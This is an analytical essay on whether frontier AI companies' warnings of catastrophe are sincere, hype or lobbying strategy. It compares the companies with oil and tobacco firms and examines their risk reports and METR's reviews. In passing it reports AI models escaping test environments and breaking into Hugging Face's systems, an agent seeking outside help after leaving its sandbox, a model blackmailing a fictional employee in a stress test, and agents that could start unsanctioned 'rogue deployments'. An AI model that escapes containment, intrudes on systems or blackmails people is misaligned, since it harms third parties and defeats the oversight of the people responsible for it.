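Barrett credits the columnist Brian Merchant with the idea of "doom marketing", in which executives exaggerate what AI can do, for good and ill, to attract investment and impress corporate and government customers. Quanta Magazine (2026) suggests that companies volunteer alarming stories about their models because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training, failures and safety breaches. The card includes an anecdote that writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have retold, but OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions that humans had used to help the model.

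Leaving out the human help makes the model look more capable, so the omission is what one would expect if the warnings were hype. But this is one anecdote, and system cards also describe failures that an advertiser would rather omit.

Other critics point to the companies' finances. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, connects the alarm to the interests of an AI company planning a large stock market listing within months. The timing is weak evidence, because frontier developers are nearly always about to launch a model or raise money. On the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests almost the opposite motive, that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending so fast. If a company's hope of raising money and its need to save money account for a warning equally well, neither tells us much about why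 the company gave it.

An incident in July 2026 made it harder to dismiss the danger as invented. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an internal testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the lesson was how "self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes", not that AI had gone rogue. OpenAI did call the incident "unprecedented", which makes its models look impressive. But it also admitted failing to contain its own test, which would appeal to few customers.

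### Danger as a barrier to rivals

The best-known statement of the moat claim came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

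Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House post. Fortune (2026) reports that he was discussing a remark by the investor Gavin Baker, who said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". A company with that ambition would have a motive to seek protection from competitors, but Baker's account is second-hand.

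If the moat claim is right, companies should support binding rules, but many have opposed them. The AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, recalls that large parts of the technology industry fought California's SB 1047 "with all their might". The bill would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies, for a narrow class of advanced models. This opposition counts against the view that the whole industry wants regulation, but it doesn't settle whether the moat claim is right, because a bill aimed at the largest companies would have done little to protect them from smaller ones. Whether safety rules shut out competitors depends on who bears the costs of complying.

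Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's co-executive director, thinks public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose all regulation, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Her theory is more modest and believable than the claim that companies have a long-range plan to ban competitors, but it is as hard to refute as Seth Baum's idea that companies might voice concern to avoid regulation.

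### Safety work as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use safety technology to influence the law. They borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in a 2003 study of file-sharing networks such as Napster. Developers can design software that puts their conduct beyond the reach of an existing law, which Wu called avoidance, or they can try to change the law, usually by lobbying.

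Companies can use privacy technology to avoid scrutiny. In its comments on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google wrote that the law should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies. It added that using them would make it difficult for companies to show that they met the draft's dataset requirements, or to give direct access to the data. Google could be right about the benefit to privacy and still gain from the reduced scrutiny.

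Yew and Judge argue that safety testing can help companies change or prevent laws. Frontier developers have voluntarily committed to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. These promises reassure people only if the tests are reliable, so companies emphasise the tests' scientific rigour. But when governments consider binding rules, they emphasise how immature the tests are. Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023, when it urged the US government to help the science mature.

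Governments, universities and the companies themselves then pay for more research on testing. Yew and Judge argue that this research makes the voluntary system look more authoritative and a law look less urgent. They call the process "backburning", after the way firefighters use a small controlled fire to stop a large one. Government testing does not necessarily give the public much more information. Britain's AI Safety Institute often did not publish its results or disclose whether companies had acted on them.

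Amodei has a point, because a law that requires a bad test may be hard to correct. But as Stephen Casper's team argued, uncertainty is no reason to delay process rules, such as a duty to assess models and report the results.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques are ineffective, and their argument does not require that anyone exaggerated the risk of extinction. It therefore supports the oil comparison at least as well as the inverted one. It also fits poorly with the moat claim, because a company that prefers voluntary standards is not seeking binding rules to keep out competitors.

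### Danger as a distraction

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, develops this complaint into a theory of how the industry defends itself. He heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Tobacco executives responded to damaging findings by asking for more research, and he notes that Meta and YouTube still do the same. In a March 2026 trial over whether their products were addictive by design, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak. He argues that on AI, executives instead flood the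 debate with warnings of future threats, which makes current harms seem small and suggests that only the makers of the systems can control them.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives signed the letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated that statement and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to water down much of the Act. He also says that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop,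 a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for high-speed rail in California.

This sequence shows that official concerns changed, but it is weak evidence of why. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave politicians a new reason to worry, whatever the companies told them. Nonprofits organised both the March letter and the May statement, and many academics signed them. The AI Act became law in 2024 and covers present-day uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so any diversion was at best partly successful. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in secret. He thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it, but he has no document like the oil industry's 1998 plan to prove it.

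He also points out that the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe, even though it had real catastrophes to fear. But if earlier industries all thought that frightening the public was bad for business, sincere worry becomes a more likely explanation for what AI executives say. Experiments can test whether warnings crowd out attention to present harms.

Talia Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, describes a different diversion, in which blame shifts from the company to the machine. Ringer argues that companies "launder responsibility" for their own decisions when they present their tools as so intelligent that they might choose to destroy humanity. Ringer starts from a declaration by winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, who objected to AI companies using famous open problems as benchmarks.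 Ringer attributes the disruption to mathematics to the people at the companies who decided to build increasingly powerful tools and rush out the results, rather than to the tools themselves. The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face attack, because although OpenAI's models found their own way out, OpenAI had chosen to run the test and was responsible for containing it. Ringer's argument holds even if the models are as dangerous as the companies say.

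### Who makes the accusation

Critics who focus on present harms want more regulation, but of a different kind. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), the linguist Emily Bender responded to the May 2023 statement by urging people to worry about the "real harms" that companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. That year she also co-wrote DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which calls for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) fears that the safety movement will give harmful and exploitative AI "a veneer of safety".

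Some of this criticism is about the quality of the science rather than corporate motives. Emily Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, argues that a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities and the scenario *AI 2027* are bad science, whoever profits from them, and calls both "disguised fan fiction". *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, by Alexander's account risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it.

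The left is also divided over these warnings. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders, a strong opponent of corporate power, for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI. An essay for the LPE Project accuses him of repeating the industry's claim that an AI revolution is near, and argues that a financial bubble is the more pressing danger.

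Advocates of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a more direct interest in the moat claim, because licensing rules could make such models hard to release. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued after the attack on his company that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, says he is not worried about extinction, but Alexander points out that LeCun also runs a $3 billion AI company. Yew and Judge include open models in their account of how companies influence the law. Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions throughout SB 1047. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial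 interests should discount these companies' reassurances for the same reason.

Opponents of regulation mostly see the warnings as a grab for power. The conservative commentator Mollie Hemingway said the aim was to keep control after Donald Trump's presidency and "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (quoted in LaChance, *Mollie Hemingway*, 2026). David Strom sees a "kernel of truth" in the warnings but thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is vanishingly small (*The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, 2026). He would make AI companies liable for the damage they cause instead of writing new regulations. Sacks and Myers West could agree that a warning serves Anthropic's interests, but Sacks would conclude that states should regulate less, while Myers West would conclude that governments should regulate more.

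### Whether the companies understate or overstate the danger

The oil comparison and the inverted comparison both rest on distrust of what companies say about their own products. If companies understate the danger, the public should want more disclosure and stricter rules against catastrophe, but if they overstate it, the public should pay less attention to their warnings. A critic can't consistently make both charges about the same statement and the same risk.

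Kayser-Bril can say without contradiction that technology companies understate the harm their products do now and overstate the harm that AI might do later, because these are separate risks.

Other critics avoid the choice by arguing that companies should act on their own warnings. Branch, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Common Dreams that if the threat justifies urgent government action, it also justifies "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" for the companies. Barrett argues that if Amodei thinks the industry must slow down, he should slow down Anthropic. Branch's argument is stronger because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor, while a binding rule would apply to its competitors too.

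A company's private records could show which comparison is right. Its internal estimates of the danger should be more alarming than its public statements if it resembles Exxon, and milder if it is exaggerating to help its business.

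## The companies' own account of their warnings and lobbying

The companies' leaders say they are worried, have said so openly for years, and oppose some bills because they are badly designed. If that is true, a developer can warn of catastrophe and lobby against a safety law without being dishonest, just as a doctor can warn of a disease and advise against a particular treatment.

Dario Amodei has made the tobacco comparison himself, saying in a CBS interview in November 2025 that AI companies that kept silent about the dangers would be repeating the conduct of cigarette and opioid makers. Some people in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's business. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he replied that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of what the company did. Anthropic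 had disclosed that its model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee in a stress test, and that hackers it believed had Chinese backing had used Claude for spying. Anthropic does well by the standard of not keeping silent. But cigarette makers also fought regulation while they went on selling, and Anthropic's openness about risks doesn't address that part of the comparison.

### Why a worried company would build AI

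Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why someone who fears AI would build it. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so he says one company that abstained would not prevent it, and authoritarian states might build it first. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company at the frontier can make everyone's models safer by publishing techniques others can copy and showing that responsible practices are possible.

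His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy has a drawback, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

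OpenAI reasoned in much the same way in 2018, saying it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In a later, looser statement of principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further, but warns that its principles may change.

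The argument depends on two judgements that outsiders can hardly check: that others would build equally powerful AI about as soon without the careful company, and that the gain in safety outweighs the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the trade is a good one. He argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that a company in second place can still push competitors toward better practices, though less powerfully. This is a real weakness in the argument, because wanting to set an example doesn't by itself justify trying to lead.

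The companies similarly explain their lobbying by saying that good rules reduce the risk, but bad ones burden the wrong companies or address the wrong danger. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, Amodei's tests for a law include sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. He also wants the search for evidence of danger to be honest enough that it could find none. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI asked for special oversight of systems more powerful than any technology yet created. The Decoder reported that they also warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". These tests are reasonable, but a company that applies them strictly can favour regulation in general and still oppose almost any bill, as OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

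### What executives have said since 2015

Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

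In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what executives across the industry had said. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned of extinction. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, had compared AI to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear of an AI overlord was overhyped. Partial exceptions included Sundar Pichai of Google, who named losing control of the technology as its downside, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement.

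Lovely argued that if talk of extinction served the big technology companies, more of their leaders would join in. This counts against the claim that the whole industry benefits from the warnings. The argument applies less to a young company, which may need the attention that a trillion-dollar company can do without.

One episode in the survey is closer to the oil industry's conduct. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. This was far less than a campaign to manufacture doubt, but by Metz's account it was an attempt to influence what lawmakers believed.

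Lovely also found that Altman's tone softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI, he specified only one downside, disruption to jobs. Lovely blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that Altman might simply have changed his mind. Altman's warnings faded as his company got richer, which gives some support to the comparison with oil companies.

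But the warnings returned in late 2025, when OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported. Days later, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team, whose head, Mustafa Suleyman, promised to pair new capabilities with safeguards. Meta had already renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence, so two of the large companies whose leaders had dismissed the danger were now openly working on the technology. Fortune (2025) described the continuing dispute between Huang and Amodei as an escalating war of words.

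Amodei's warnings grew more urgent during 2026. In January he wrote that superhuman AI could cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

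In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on, but on 12 September he called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

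He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn from them how to control dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, he said, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. Neither reason makes China more likely to slow down. To deal with this, he says the United States should seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls, and that the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions.

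The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. Amodei noted that some coordination between competitors would need government support for legal reasons, and a lawsuit has since accused the leading companies of an illegal agreement.

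Three days before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's wish for a slower race too. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, but *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that he added that pacing did not mean stopping.

On 23 September, executives from three AI companies briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Jerusalem Post had listed the speakers as Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*). BNN Bloomberg reported that they spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman asked countries to adopt shared standards. Yoshua Bengio went further, calling for governments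 to license frontier AI and telling the Council that AI companies admit the catastrophic risks (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). An industry that wanted to avoid regulation would not normally admit to risks that its critics could cite in arguing for it.

Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to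 a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and a better model scores lower. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a week earlier. A limit on perplexity might not hold back abilities that it does not measure. For example, developers could use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

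### What these steps have cost

Talk of a slowdown is cheap, so the steps that cost money, time or staff are better evidence of what the companies believe.

| Step in 2026 | What the company gave up |
|---|---|
| Speeches to the Security Council, 23 September | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models, 26 September | Development time |
| Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares this year | Earlier access to public investors |
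| Anthropic's delay to its next generation of models, announced 30 November | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve | Earlier revenue from the launches that slipped |
| Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety and security | More than 100 people, after dozens in recent months |
| Anthropic's wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones | 14 days per model |
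| OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits, 30 November | Nothing until companies agree on a limit |

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the pause was a response to a failure. According to Luo (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the Beijing News, an AI agent had found a way out of its closed training environment and asked an outside chatbot for help with its task. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. Any responsible company would have paused after that. Luo finds the decision to postpone the share listing more unusual. Altman's stated reason for postponing it was that much safety work remained.

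Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity because no incident forced it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can't show that the delay was profitable, but investors evidently did not see it as a serious loss.

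Other conduct fits the companies' account less well. *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (Lovely, 2026) discusses a report that OpenAI had trained its Astra model with a technique that makes models more capable but harder to understand. Developers had previously avoided such methods. Three months later, OpenAI proposed that the first capability limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the report is right, OpenAI had weakened the safeguard it now wants the whole industry to rely on.

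### Why sincerity may not be enough

Critics can accept that the executives mean what they say and still object to their lobbying, because a sincere objection can delay a law as much as a cynical one. An oil executive who opposed the Kyoto Protocol out of a sincere belief that it would ruin the economy would still have helped to block it. The companies can fairly reply that some bills are bad, but then they should say what they would accept instead.

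Amodei now wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace of development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as saying that such a law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He adds that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only to weaken regulation would have little reason to ask for these things. It is much harder to hold OpenAI to its plan, because the plan contains no figures and nobody enforces it.

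Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei believes what he writes but was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did the testing it wanted the government to require of others. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's backers pay them well, they have a reason to be lenient. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares them, have power because the law puts them in the banks. Amodei partly meets this objection in his November essay by including the evaluators in his proposed law, though who would pay them still matters.

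Karpf's explanation does not account for the timing. In January, Axios was already describing Anthropic's AI as the most powerful and popular system for business, yet Amodei still opposed a slowdown. Something other than being ahead must have changed his mind, plausibly the events of the summer.

Anthropic's most convenient belief is an older one, that careful people should build the technology. It lets the company do what any ambitious company would do anyway. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptably small, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can rely on this promise only if they can see the evidence Anthropic would use to decide.

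## What the companies know that the public does not

Exxon's staff wrote their most candid memos around 1980, and most people learned of them only after journalists published some in 2015. Some of what AI developers write in private has reached outsiders within months. Much of it comes through METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and has persuaded several developers to show it internal documents. In 2026 METR read both the public and the private version of an Anthropic report that assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's own models. METR does not appear to have published such a comparison for any other developer. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from a company that shared its files, and outsiders cannot measure the difference between what other companies write privately and what they publish unless those companies share theirs too.

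### Two versions of one risk report

The two versions differ over a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company plans to have as its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the text in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

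Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. It fears that each generation of AI will speed up work on the next. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of the extreme case, in which AI improves within a year by as much as it once would have from a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in resources. By the time the threshold is met, Anthropic also plans to have ambitious new security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and in-house testers who find more holes in its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Mowshowitz thought in August that the company was not close to having all of this. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer finding that the threshold had not yet been met.

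Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

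Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 comes to about 11 days of progress at the old pace, far less than anyone can measure. The public version was misleading because it gave a firm answer to a question that Anthropic privately considered close.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's position then changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing and the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

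| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report, covering the period to 15 July | AI speeds up research, but not yet by a factor of two |
| 14 August | Private version of the same report | Just below two, though more than two is plausible |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by mid-July |
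| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

Zinner argues that the last two entries, which look contradictory, can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. In the filing, Anthropic said it had reached this decision because of its "overall rate of progress" and the abilities it expected later models to have, not because of anything its current models had done. This is a fair reading of the threshold, which covers expectations as well as observations. But it also covered expectations in August, when the company told the public "not yet".

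Anthropic's private estimate was slightly more alarming than its public one, as the oil comparison predicts. If the company were exaggerating the danger to help its business, the private estimate should have been milder. But the public warning from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was closer to the private report than the company's official assessment was. When he called for a slowdown four weeks after the risk report, he gave this acceleration as one of his reasons. Exxon's executives, by contrast, were more reassuring in public than their scientists were in private.

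METR had found fault with Anthropic's reasoning on this subject before. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. It shared additional private material with METR, but METR still concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but the public had to take it partly on trust.

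### Evidence that METR saw but could not print

METR published a second, more ambitious study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

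Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis for the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
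|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Someone who saw only these index scores could reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. METR was more confident because it had seen other evidence, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. For example, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the redacted version, notes that Anthropic removed the reasons for thinking AI was the main cause.

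Cotra concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She was right to doubt "not yet", but METR's estimate does not quite prove that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace of progress with the fastest pace sustained before AI did much of the work. METR instead used the 19 months to October 2025 as its baseline, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the time before late 2025. A slow baseline makes the later increase look larger than it would under the policy's comparison.

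Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a company that fears a race would have good grounds to keep its methods from rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers who can't see what was removed can't tell which motive led to any particular cut. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and added that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

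The hidden evidence mattered because well-informed outsiders had been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace. The models that Anthropic used only internally made that explanation untenable.

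Mowshowitz has little sympathy with anyone who was surprised. He points out that people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information was grim. Anthropic had published internal data in June in *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The companies had been open about the direction of change but had kept back the evidence a sceptic would need to check its speed.

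### When a private number looks worse than it is

Private figures can also exaggerate a gap. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If this figure had leaked in a memo, many readers would have compared it with the public "not yet by a factor of 2" and concluded that Anthropic had lied.

Cotra's arithmetic shows that the two figures are compatible. AI capabilities grow partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find methods that use it more efficiently. Suppose computing power contributes *c* to growth each year and better methods contribute *m*. If *c* stays the same, doubling total growth requires methods to contribute 2(*c* + *m*) − *c*, or *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old contribution. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds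 to *c* being between half of *m* and equal to *m*.

Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, discoveries increase only with the square root of labour, so tripling discoveries takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour. She then raises the estimate to roughly ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

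Her result matches the polls surprisingly well, but the polls are weak confirmation because staff voted with emoji, METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The calculation is more useful as a warning about interpreting leaks. Exxon's scientists and executives were discussing the same quantity, the warming that carbon dioxide would cause, so their statements can be compared directly. An engineer's sense of speed and a company's rate of progress are different quantities, so a large gap between them is not evidence of deceit.

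### Who may look, and on what terms

METR had tried a broader arrangement earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could reveal in a public report on all four. The public report concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

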